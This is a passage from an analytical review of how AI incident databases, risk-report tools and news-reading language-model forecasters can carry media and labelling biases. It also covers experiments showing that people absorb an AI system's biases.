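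A harm must pass all six stages to enter the database, so its chance of entering is the product of its chances at each stage. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, and the case has a 90% chance of passing each stage once it has passed the ones before. Its chance of entering the database is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If that case has a 30% chance at each stage, its overall chance is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. Being a third as likely to pass each stage makes it 729 times less likely to enter the database. With ten such chatbot cases and 1,000 unfairly refused loans, the database would contain, on average, about five of the chatbot cases and fewer than one of the loans. These percentages are invented, but they show how modest filtering at each stage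 can make the more common problem look like the rarer one.

Journalists' choices are among the strongest influences on which incidents reach these databases. Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and they warn that the media favour surprising or controversial cases. Almost all the articles attached to the incidents were in English. A handful of people had each submitted hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors of the database. One said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

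Some entries, like the discovered incidents in police records, exist only because someone went looking for them. For example, seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the database's focus on such cases partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents to help policymakers decide which risks to tackle first. They point out that their two source databases define an incident as a single event. A gradual harm, such as a loss of critical thinking across a society, is therefore unlikely to appear. They acknowledge that their sample probably misrepresents how common the harms are. They also had to guess at severity, and assumed the worst case when an article left it unclear whether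 anyone had been harmed.

Collecting more news helps with some of these problems. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched 683 million records, mostly English and Chinese news, and found about 777,000 reports of AI risk. They set aside two-thirds of these, mainly because the articles did not name a concrete actor, an AI system, and a time or place. Without those details, software cannot tell whether two articles describe the same event. They grouped the remaining reports into 54,386 incidents, of which 30% had only one article and the most heavily covered had 151. About two-thirds of the remaining reports came from Chinese sources, so the collection depends much less on English. But the credit-scoring model would probably still be excluded at the last stage.

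News coverage of self-driving car incidents can be checked against a better source, because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, raised the correlation to only 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

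The comparison is a little unfair to the database, since the state's list includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. But car crashes are sudden and visible, and the machine involved is easy to identify. If the database covers crashes this poorly, it is unlikely to do better with harms that are harder to see.

### From past incidents to a risk report

Developers often publish a "model card" with an AI model, a document that describes its uses and limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined about 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies of another card's. The researchers built RiskRAG to draft better ones. It draws on the 2,672 cards with original risk sections and on 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and it works as follows:

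1. RiskRAG converts the description of the new model into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to find the most similar model cards and incidents, ten of each in the version the researchers preferred.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extracts the risks from these documents. It drops or adapts those that do not fit the new model and rewrites the rest in a standard format that starts with a verb, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions".
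3. A language model also proposes realistic uses for the new model, keeps the four likeliest, and links each risk to the uses it could affect.
4. The system collects ways of reducing the risks from the similar cards and matches them to the list.
5. It ranks a risk higher if it affects more of the four uses, and higher again if it came from a real incident.

The last step passes the database's skew on to the reader. In an example from Rao and colleagues, disclosing personal data ranks above reproducing the biases in a model's training data, because the disclosure risk came from an incident. Bias spread over thousands of small decisions often lacks the date and identifiable victims that a leak has, so it is less likely to be recorded as an incident and therefore ranks lower. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding other databases. That would correct for the quirks of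 one team of editors, but the other databases also draw largely on the news.

The first test compared RiskRAG's output with the risk sections of 215 popular model cards. RiskRAG found about 75% of the risks that the cards listed, and about 20% of its suggestions matched something on the card. The cards were incomplete, so the unmatched suggestions were not necessarily wrong. But RiskRAG could only score well by finding risks that developers already write about.

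Rao and colleagues then asked 50 AI developers to write an email to their manager requesting approval to use a language model in hiring. The developers rated RiskRAG's reports at 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, against 3.40 for the original cards, and 74% preferred RiskRAG. These ratings measure how thorough the reports seemed to the developers, who could not account for missing risks they did not know about.

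In a larger study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two AI models. They then read about a real incident, along with either a RiskRAG report or the original cards, and could change their choice. Three raters counted the risks and remedies in each person's explanation and graded its reasoning. Developers and designers named more risks and reasoned better with RiskRAG, while the improvement among media professionals could have been due to chance. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading either document. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues see the lost confidence as a sign of more careful thought, and the participants' comments give this some support.

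Neither study measured which risks readers overlooked. People may have named more risks simply because the report gave them more to repeat. Someone who reads a list of ten risks might also stop looking for an eleventh, much as Skitka's students missed events that their automated aid did not flag. To test these possibilities, researchers would need an independent list of the relevant risks, including some that the tool leaves out, and a comparison group that lists risks without seeing a report.

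The same design could test AHA! and Farsight, two other tools in which language models suggest harms that a planned system might cause. An unfamiliar suggestion could remind people of related harms or limit their thinking to the categories on the screen. Rao and colleagues' results are consistent with either effect.

### Forecasts of incident counts

A forecasting project from January 2026 used data from the AI Incident Database to predict how many incidents the database would record each year until 2030. In its model, the count grows by a constant factor each year, with faster growth after about 2021, and recent data get more weight. The project predicted that the yearly count would grow 6- to 11-fold within five years, or 43% to 62% a year.

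To test the model, the forecasters trained it on earlier years and predicted the counts for 2022 to 2024. They compared its predictions with a simple extrapolation that carried the recent average forward. The model was not more accurate every year, but it was much more accurate in 2024, when the count surged. This is weak evidence for the model, because a forecast of no growth will do badly in a surge. A forecast that continued the recent growth rate would have been a fairer comparison. The forecasters also used the errors from these tests to set the width of their uncertainty ranges, so the tests cannot confirm that the ranges are right.

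The model also assumes that incidents occur independently, so the variance of the counts should roughly equal their mean. Abraham and colleagues found a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on self-driving cars and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Incidents and their coverage seem to come in bursts, which makes any single year harder to predict.

The forecast may still be useful for planning how many editors the database will need, but it is much less useful for estimating harm. According to the forecasters, a single person compiled half of the reports, so if that person stopped, AI would appear to become safer even if it caused as much harm as before.

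Kinds of incident that nobody has recorded yet are harder to forecast. The model divides each year's total among seven fixed categories, so a new kind of harm would be counted in one of them, and the forecast would not show that it was new. For example, the deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed begin in March 2017, so a model trained on earlier records would have had no deepfakes to extrapolate from. The total might still be about right if new kinds of harm keep appearing at the usual pace, but people could not tell from it what to prepare for.

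The forecasters advised policymakers to focus on misuse, misinformation and system failures, the three categories with the fastest predicted growth. If investigators then looked harder for those harms, they would find more of them, and the next forecast would be higher. This would be the same feedback loop as in predictive policing, though here it is only a possibility.

### Correcting for use, delay and attention

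A count of incidents mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the first two. Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were cases of individual people, and the rest were safety tests and stories summarising a wider problem.

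To estimate the real numbers, Mengesha and colleagues started from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. About 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and newer models handled such conversations better. Applying these figures to all chatbots gave the following estimates:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
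| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

The estimates suggest that each chatbot conversation became safer while the total number of harmful responses rose, but someone who saw only the database would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The estimates extend one company's account of its own product to competitors that may do worse. After allowing for rough errors in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per use had risen. The rest was too close to call. They declined to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts.

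Insurers want a similar ratio for AI as a whole. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines database entries, lawsuits and AI companies' enforcement figures, such as the number of banned accounts, into an index of incidents. This index grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, and leaving out any one source still gave a clear fall.

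Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, takes this as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable, but adds that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend. The share of harms recorded may also have changed. Each failure may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention to AI. If the recorded share halved, the ratio would halve even if the true rate of harm stayed the same.

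Reporting delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. For self-driving cars, the delay between an incident and its report averaged 170 days, whereas for deepfakes since 2021 the median was one day. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by "nowcasting", which estimates how many cases have yet to be reported. If 60% of incidents usually reach a database within six months, and it has 30 entries for the month six months ago, the corrected figure is 30/0.6, or 50. The correction cannot recover incidents that nobody reports, and it will be inaccurate if the delays change.

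Abraham and colleagues combined the correction for delay with adjustments for use and attention. They had no figures on how many people make deepfakes, so they estimated use from the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight popular deepfake tools. They estimated attention from Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted number began rising in March 2022.

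Correcting for publicity this way is sensible, but it can also remove part of the real risk, because people sometimes search for deepfakes after fraudsters have started using them. GitHub stars are a rough measure of how many people use a tool, and an even rougher one of how many people those users target.

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could divide incidents by the miles driven in California. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change in the rate.

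Interpreting the adjusted figures still required judgement. A fixed rule classified deepfakes since 2022 as common but contained. Abraham and colleagues overruled it and classified them as uncontained, because nothing had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. They concluded that statistics alone could not settle such questions and proposed that expert panels decide, using the adjusted data.

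### Whether readers anchor on these reports

A panel that sees an incident count before forming its own view is like the building inspector who reads the score first. Abraham and colleagues give an example of how readily people accept statements from incident databases. The AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The example does not show that anyone changed an estimate of risk.

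In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue that anchoring affects companies that score the risks of their own AI systems. They say that a colleague's first estimate constrains later ones and that memorable incidents get too much weight. They base this on general research into judgement, including Tversky and Kahneman's. They propose replacing overall guesses with 64 observable factors, such as whether anyone has tested a system for bias. This could reduce the influence of a first estimate, but some of the factors are themselves records of past incidents, so harms that are seldom recorded could still receive low scores.

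The works discussed here provide no direct evidence that regulators, executives or developers anchor on incident counts or on the reports built from them. Rao and colleagues came closest, because their participants chose between models before and after reading. But the participants never estimated how likely a harm was, so their weight on advice cannot be calculated. A direct test could give officials the same case file and ask them to estimate the probability of harm, then show a random half of them the raw incident count and the other half the rate per use, and ask again.

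## Language models that estimate risk from the news

Some forecasting systems use a language model to read the news directly instead of relying on an incident database. A client asks, for example, how likely a government is to ban a product by June, and the system searches for articles and returns a probability. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic forecasts regulatory changes for a large American company and has worked for the British government. Journalists' choices already skew incident databases, and they also affect these risk estimates because the model reads the articles just before it answers.

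### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built several forecasters on a widely used design. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and writes five search queries.
2. A search tool retrieves the 20 best-matching articles from the 60 days before the forecast.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten that score at least 4.
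4. The model summarises these articles in bullet points.
5. The model reasons its way to a probability five separate times, because its answers vary from run to run, and the system takes the median.

The median protects the forecast from one odd answer but not from misleading articles, because all five answers use the same summary. The 60-day limit is also a strict form of recency weighting, since older information affects the forecast only if a recent article mentions it or the model learned it in training.

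### Coverage and likelihood

Suppose that 15% of railway pay disputes end in a strike. Newspapers report fears of a strike in 90% of the disputes that end in one and in 45% of those that don't. Such a report is twice as likely if a strike is coming, so it should double the odds from 15:85 to 30:85, or a probability of 26%. If three newspapers print the same agency story, the probability should stay at 26%. A forecaster who treats them as three independent reports will double the odds three times and arrive at 59%.

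These numbers are invented, but a news search about a possible event has both problems. It returns many versions of the same story, and most of the coverage gives reasons the event might happen, because few journalists report, for example, that railway workers are content.

Lu and Zhang tested their forecasters on 500 questions from prediction platforms, and the event in question happened for 15% of them. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an average probability of 0.33 without news and 0.49 with it.

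They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, and answering 0.15 to all of these questions would give 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15², or about 0.127.

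| Forecast | Average probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without news | 0.33 | 0.159 |
| Model with news | 0.49 | 0.250 |
| Model with news, one article at a time | not given | 0.222 |
| Model with news, base rates stressed, stricter filtering | 0.39 | 0.184 |
| Always the base rate | 0.15 | 0.127 |
| Prediction-market price | not given | 0.074 |

With news, the model scored no better than someone who always answers 0.5. The articles still contained some useful information, because the model became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Its score worsened mainly because the overall level of its probabilities was further off. A Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error rose from 0.18 without news to 0.34 with it, which increased its square by 0.083, about nine-tenths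 of the deterioration in the score.

Lu and Zhang call this lean towards "yes" an optimism bias, and found that forecasts were higher on questions for which the system had kept more articles. Another possible explanation is that conflicting articles make a model less certain and push its forecasts towards 0.5, which may look like a bias towards "yes" when most answers are "no". Testing the system on questions that mostly resolved "yes" would distinguish between these explanations.

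For the first of the two remedies in the table, Lu and Zhang had the model forecast once from each article alone and once from no article, and took the median. In the railway example, the model would forecast 26% from each of the three copies of the agency story and 15% without an article, so the median would be 26% rather than 59%. But with this method the model can't combine facts from different articles, such as the number of votes a strike needs and the number the union expects.

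For the second remedy, they instructed the model to pay attention to base rates and discount speculation, and kept at most five articles, each with a relevance of 5 or more. They made these changes together, so the improvement could have come from either. The model still did worse than it had without any news, and every version did worse than the constant answer of 0.15. A forecaster can only give that answer if the base rate is known in advance from records of similar questions.

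### News that turned right answers wrong

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four larger models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten snippets published before the question was written. Averaged over the four models, the share of correct yes-or-no answers changed as follows:

| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
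| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Each topic had only 25 questions, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Across all topics, news made little difference. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, went from 94 correct answers to 99 with news, while the other three each got three to six fewer right.

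Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some cannot be right. GPT-4.1 answered 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions correctly and received a score of 0.40. The score could not have exceeded 0.34, even if the model had been barely confident in its correct answers and certain of its wrong ones. The scoring may have treated confidence in a "no" as a probability of "yes".

Researchers describe three kinds of error that news can cause. In recency bias, recent headlines outweigh a longer history. In rumour anchoring, the model treats speculation as established fact. The third error is a changed definition, where the news leads the model to misread a term in the question. For example, a model asked about applications to an academic programme called MATS was given articles on the Mid-America Trucking Show, and it answered about the show instead.

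The example of rumour anchoring is a question about whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered "no" with 85% confidence, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. After receiving headlines from late April and May suggesting that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it answered "yes" with 65% confidence. The tariffs did not go above 150%. The model's implied probability of "yes" had risen from 0.15 to 0.65, so its Brier score worsened from 0.02 to 0.42. The headlines were about what might happen, but a "yes" required the tariff to be in force by the deadline. Even the rise they mentioned would not have been enough, because the tariff had to be above 150%.

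Karkar and Chopra illustrate these errors with examples in which a model answered correctly without news and incorrectly with it, but they don't count how often each error occurred. News must also have helped models correct many wrong answers, since accuracy in finance rose.

### Better searches and newer models

The search for news may have caused part of the trouble in both studies. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, compared search methods on a set of questions called ForecastBench. Without news, its forecaster had a Brier score of 0.123. A fixed list of three queries to the weaker of two search services improved this only to 0.122. The score was 0.114 when the model used the better service and could choose each search based on what it had already found. On the questions from prediction markets, this adaptive searching improved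 the score from 0.116 to 0.085.

Tests on past events can make search look more useful than it is, however, because later articles may reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) reports a much worse problem. When the researchers repeated their searches after the events, one service returned results that virtually gave away the answer to 92% of the questions they sampled, despite date filters.

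To avoid this, Tao and colleagues saved search results for 150 questions every two days in September 2026, while the questions were still open, and later gave the results to current models. All the models did better with news than without it. GPT-5.6 Terra's Brier score improved from 0.260 to 0.217 and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 0.300 to 0.218, while the market price scored 0.176. News made Lu and Zhang's small model perform worse, but these results show that it does not have that effect on all language models.

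The newer models also showed little sign of overreacting to the latest headlines, provided that they had their own notes on earlier batches of articles. Between 92% and 95% of the articles they cited came from the newest batch, but this is partly because the system showed them that batch alongside the notes. Without the notes, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its forecast by an average of 8.4 percentage points from one batch to the next. This was more than the market moved, and only half of the changes were in the same direction as the market's. With the notes, the average change was 4.5 points, less than the market's, so if anything the model reacted too little.

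The models slightly outperformed the market when the articles pointed towards the eventual outcome, and their whole disadvantage came from cases where the evidence was mixed or pointed the wrong way. In the worst of these cases, missing facts accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misread facts. For example, the articles projected that a new album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week, while traders were almost certain that it would pass 50,000. It sold 61,000. Changing the search service altered Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four main models. Buyers of such forecasts should therefore ask which search service the system uses as well as which model.

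Language models may be particularly weak on political questions. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 150 prediction markets. Web search improved every model's overall score but made seven of the ten worse on political questions. GPT-5.2's error on these was about equal to the market's without search and 48% larger with it. The paper gives no margins of error, and each topic had only 30 markets.

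The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records, although the institute had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the start-ups argues in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the systems' main advantage is how quickly they can look up base rates for almost every part of a question. If so, the best systems now routinely use base rates,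 the remedy that partly fixed Lu and Zhang's small model.

### Readers who stop saying "I don't know"

A news-reading system can return a probability even when its search has found nothing useful, whereas a careful analyst might say that the evidence is too thin for an estimate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people remain willing to withhold an answer when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult a chatbot.

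The researchers chose the questions because the chatbot got them wrong almost every time. The experiments therefore show what people do when AI is wrong, but not how often it misleads them in ordinary use.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Among participants with no money at stake, those without the chatbot got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2% right, so some people with the chatbot must have missed questions they would have got right without it. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

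Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the third experiment, these payments made people consult the chatbot slightly less often, and those with access to it got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. In the fourth, participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question. Those with the chatbot declined to answer 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

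Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the chatbot was not sensible delegation, because its advice was wrong. But nobody had told the participants this, and many would have known chatbots as a fairly reliable source of facts. With equal gains and losses, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Someone who trusted the chatbot as much as these participants said they did should have answered. Collins raised much the same objection to the early experiments on anchoring. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a chatbot that is usually right.

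### A biased assistant that still helped

The best-known experiment on forecasting with a language model had a much more encouraging result. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of refugees crossing the Mediterranean and the number of commercial flights in operation. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The comparison group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

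The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%. The overconfident assistant did better because of one question about the computing power of the bitcoin network, which many participants apparently confused with the price of bitcoin. Without that question, the reductions were 41% and 29%. Every group had a chatbot, so it is unclear how either assistant would compare with no AI at all.

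The two experiments probably differ mainly because a wrong number can still be useful. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly about commercial flights, its forecast was 46% too high. Yet the people who used it had less than a tenth of the comparison group's error on that question, presumably because many people have no idea how many planes are in the air. A wrong uniform colour, by contrast, is no closer to the truth than a blind guess. On refugees, the overconfident assistant's own forecast was 471% too high, and its users did about as well as the comparison group. Users of the good assistant roughly halved their error.

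Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing a forecast in numbers may also have made people think harder. Their design can't confirm this, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate what caused the improvement.

The median forecast, again leaving out bitcoin, had an error of 0.15 in the comparison group, 0.11 in the group with the good assistant and 0.28 in the group with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant's direct forecasts were too high on all six questions, and taking a median does not remove an error that everyone shares. An assistant can therefore make a committee's combined forecast less accurate even while making each member more accurate. This result is exploratory and comes from five questions, but it is what one would expect if readers moved towards a common, biased number.

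How people use the assistant may matter too. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 77 people who forecast real prediction markets. On a Brier scale multiplied by 100, where lower is better, people without AI scored 14.7 and the models alone averaged 5.5. The 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 10.4. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine who questioned the model and explored what it might be missing scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5.

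Ming sorted people into these styles after watching them work, so the styles may not have caused the results, and two of the groups were tiny. But the poor result for people who checked a guess suggests that the standard advice to form one's own view first helps only if the reader is prepared to change that view.

### Forecasts that feed on forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that experienced forecasters had absorbed the biases of language models. Three older models from different companies made very similar errors on 568 questions (average correlation 0.77), so a second model's opinion would have added little. All three leaned towards "yes". Spiro then examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would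 expect from both approaching the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, and the Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to follow them.

Unlike police records, nearly all the outcomes of these forecasting questions are independent of where anyone chose to look, as with whether a tariff passed 150%. Developers can therefore use them to find and correct a bias towards "yes". But many questions about risk never get a clear answer. An official who wants to know how a ban would affect the number of accidents will see only what happens with the ban or what happens without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

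A feedback loop could also develop through prediction markets. Giving Alur and colleagues' forecaster the market price improved its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075, which makes sense as long as the price reflects other people's judgement. But Mantic's co-founder told The Straits Times that customers already use its forecasts when trading, and that this is probably having a small effect on markets. If models with similar errors account for much of the trading, the price given to a model will partly reflect its own errors. Tao and colleagues hid the price from their models in their main tests, as did Lee and colleagues, and a risk office could do the same if it wants the forecast as a second opinion.

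## Experiments in which people learn a model's bias

In the loop arithmetic, a bias can only keep growing if people carry it over into judgements they make before seeing the model's next output. Most experiments on advice cannot detect this, because they measure what people do with a score or forecast in front of them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants in all, that measured what people had learned from an AI system by the time they reached the next case.

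### Sad faces

Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers used faces blended from sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so every array had a correct answer, and for exactly half of the arrays that answer was "more sad". Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points.

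The bias faded with practice. Participants answered "more sad" for 57% of the arrays in the first quarter of the trials and for 52% after that, so more than half of the total bias came from the early answers. Glickman and Sharot used all 5,000 answers to train an image-recognition network. On 300 new arrays, half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human labels.

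The network was right 66% of the time and the people it had learned from 63%, so checking only its overall accuracy would have raised little concern. But these figures imply that the network got about 81% of the sad arrays right and only about half of the happy ones, while the people got about 66% and 60%.

Next, 50 new participants judged 150 arrays alone and then 300 with the network's help. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could switch. They switched in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed with them. In a separate experiment, people who could change their answers without seeing anyone else's did so 4% of the time.

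More importantly, the participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that array, shifted toward "more sad". Working alone, they had answered "more sad" for 49.9% of the arrays. With the network, this rose to an average of 56.3%. The figure was 50.7% in the first 50 arrays and 61.4% in the last 50, by which point people had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias. Since they had not yet seen the network's answer for that array, they could not have been anchoring on it and had instead learned a general tendency to answer "more sad".

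### Noise as a cause of amplification

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network had turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one because people's answers contained many inconsistent errors. To test this, they retrained the network on two artificial sets of labels, both with the same 3-point bias. Apart from the bias, one set was correct and the other was random.

| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
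|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers (63% correct) | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with 53% "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

After training on the random labels, the network answered "more sad" for every array. This is the best strategy for predicting those labels, because nothing in the pictures helps to predict them and the more common label is right 53% of the time instead of 50%. When the labels are correct, the picture nearly always determines the label, so a slight imbalance has little influence. When the labels are people's answers, the effect falls in between, because the picture predicts the answers well for obvious arrays but poorly for difficult ones, where the network can improve its accuracy by favouring the more common label.

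The exaggeration also depends on the network having to choose between two answers. A model that reported probabilities could have given a 53% chance of "more sad" for every randomly labelled array, which would have kept its average bias at 3 points. Converting each 53% to "more sad" would raise the bias back to 50 points. An office that converts risk scores into "high risk" and "low risk" can therefore exaggerate a bias in this way even if the scores do not.

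In the loop arithmetic, the amplification factor for the faces would be about 5, compared with 1.5 in the worked examples, and the bias would grow unless more than 80% of the labels were free of it. But the factor depends on the labels as well as the model. The same network had a factor of 1 with nearly clean labels and 17 with random ones, so a bias that is harmless when people judge consistently could become serious when they are mostly guessing.

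### Human partners and swapped labels

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants saw 100 arrays along with the answers of people from the first stage, and then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the original 53%. Another 50 people then saw these participants' answers, just as others had seen the network's. They changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements, and their own first answers barely shifted, from 50.6% "more sad" to 51.5%.

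In this comparison, the network's answers were more biased than people's answers, and the participants also knew that the network's answers came from a machine. To separate these two differences, the researchers misled two further groups of 50 participants about who was answering.

| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
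|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | Network | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

How often people switched their answers depended much more on what they believed about the source than on the answers it gave. The answers had more effect on what people learned, although believing that the source was an AI made the bias grow faster over time. People who thought the AI was a person switched half as often as those who knew it was an AI, but they still absorbed a good part of its bias. Hiding that a score comes from a machine might therefore make readers defer to it less without stopping them from learning its errors.

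Glickman and Sharot suggest that people learn quickly from a model partly because its answers are more consistent than a person's. Like Collins, they accept that learning from a model can be rational for someone who believes it is better at the task. In the faces experiment, that belief would have been roughly correct, because the network was slightly more accurate than the people who labelled its training data.

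### Moving dots and financial managers

The second experiment began with people who had no bias. In each trial, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They then decided how much weight to give their own estimate and how much to give an algorithm's before seeing the algorithm's estimate, so they had to judge the algorithm by its earlier estimates.

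Each participant worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. The accurate one always gave the correct percentage, and the biased one gave an answer that was on average 25 points too high. The noisy one made errors of about the same size as the biased one, but in both directions. The table shows the participants' own estimates, before any weighting:

| | Average bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
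| Working alone | 0.6 points | 15.0 points |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 points | 13.5 points |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 points | 14.4 points |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 points | 14.7 points |

The biased algorithm, whose own bias was 25 points, shifted people's estimates by about 2 points and did not significantly increase their average error. The noisy algorithm was just as inaccurate but caused no detectable bias, presumably because its errors had no consistent pattern to learn. In a longer version, 50 people worked with only the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

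People can learn accuracy from a model in the same way they learn its bias. In the main experiment, the accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates by about a tenth. In a five-block version with another 50 people, the error fell by an average of 3.6 points and kept falling as they went on. People gave these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they were not simply copying it.

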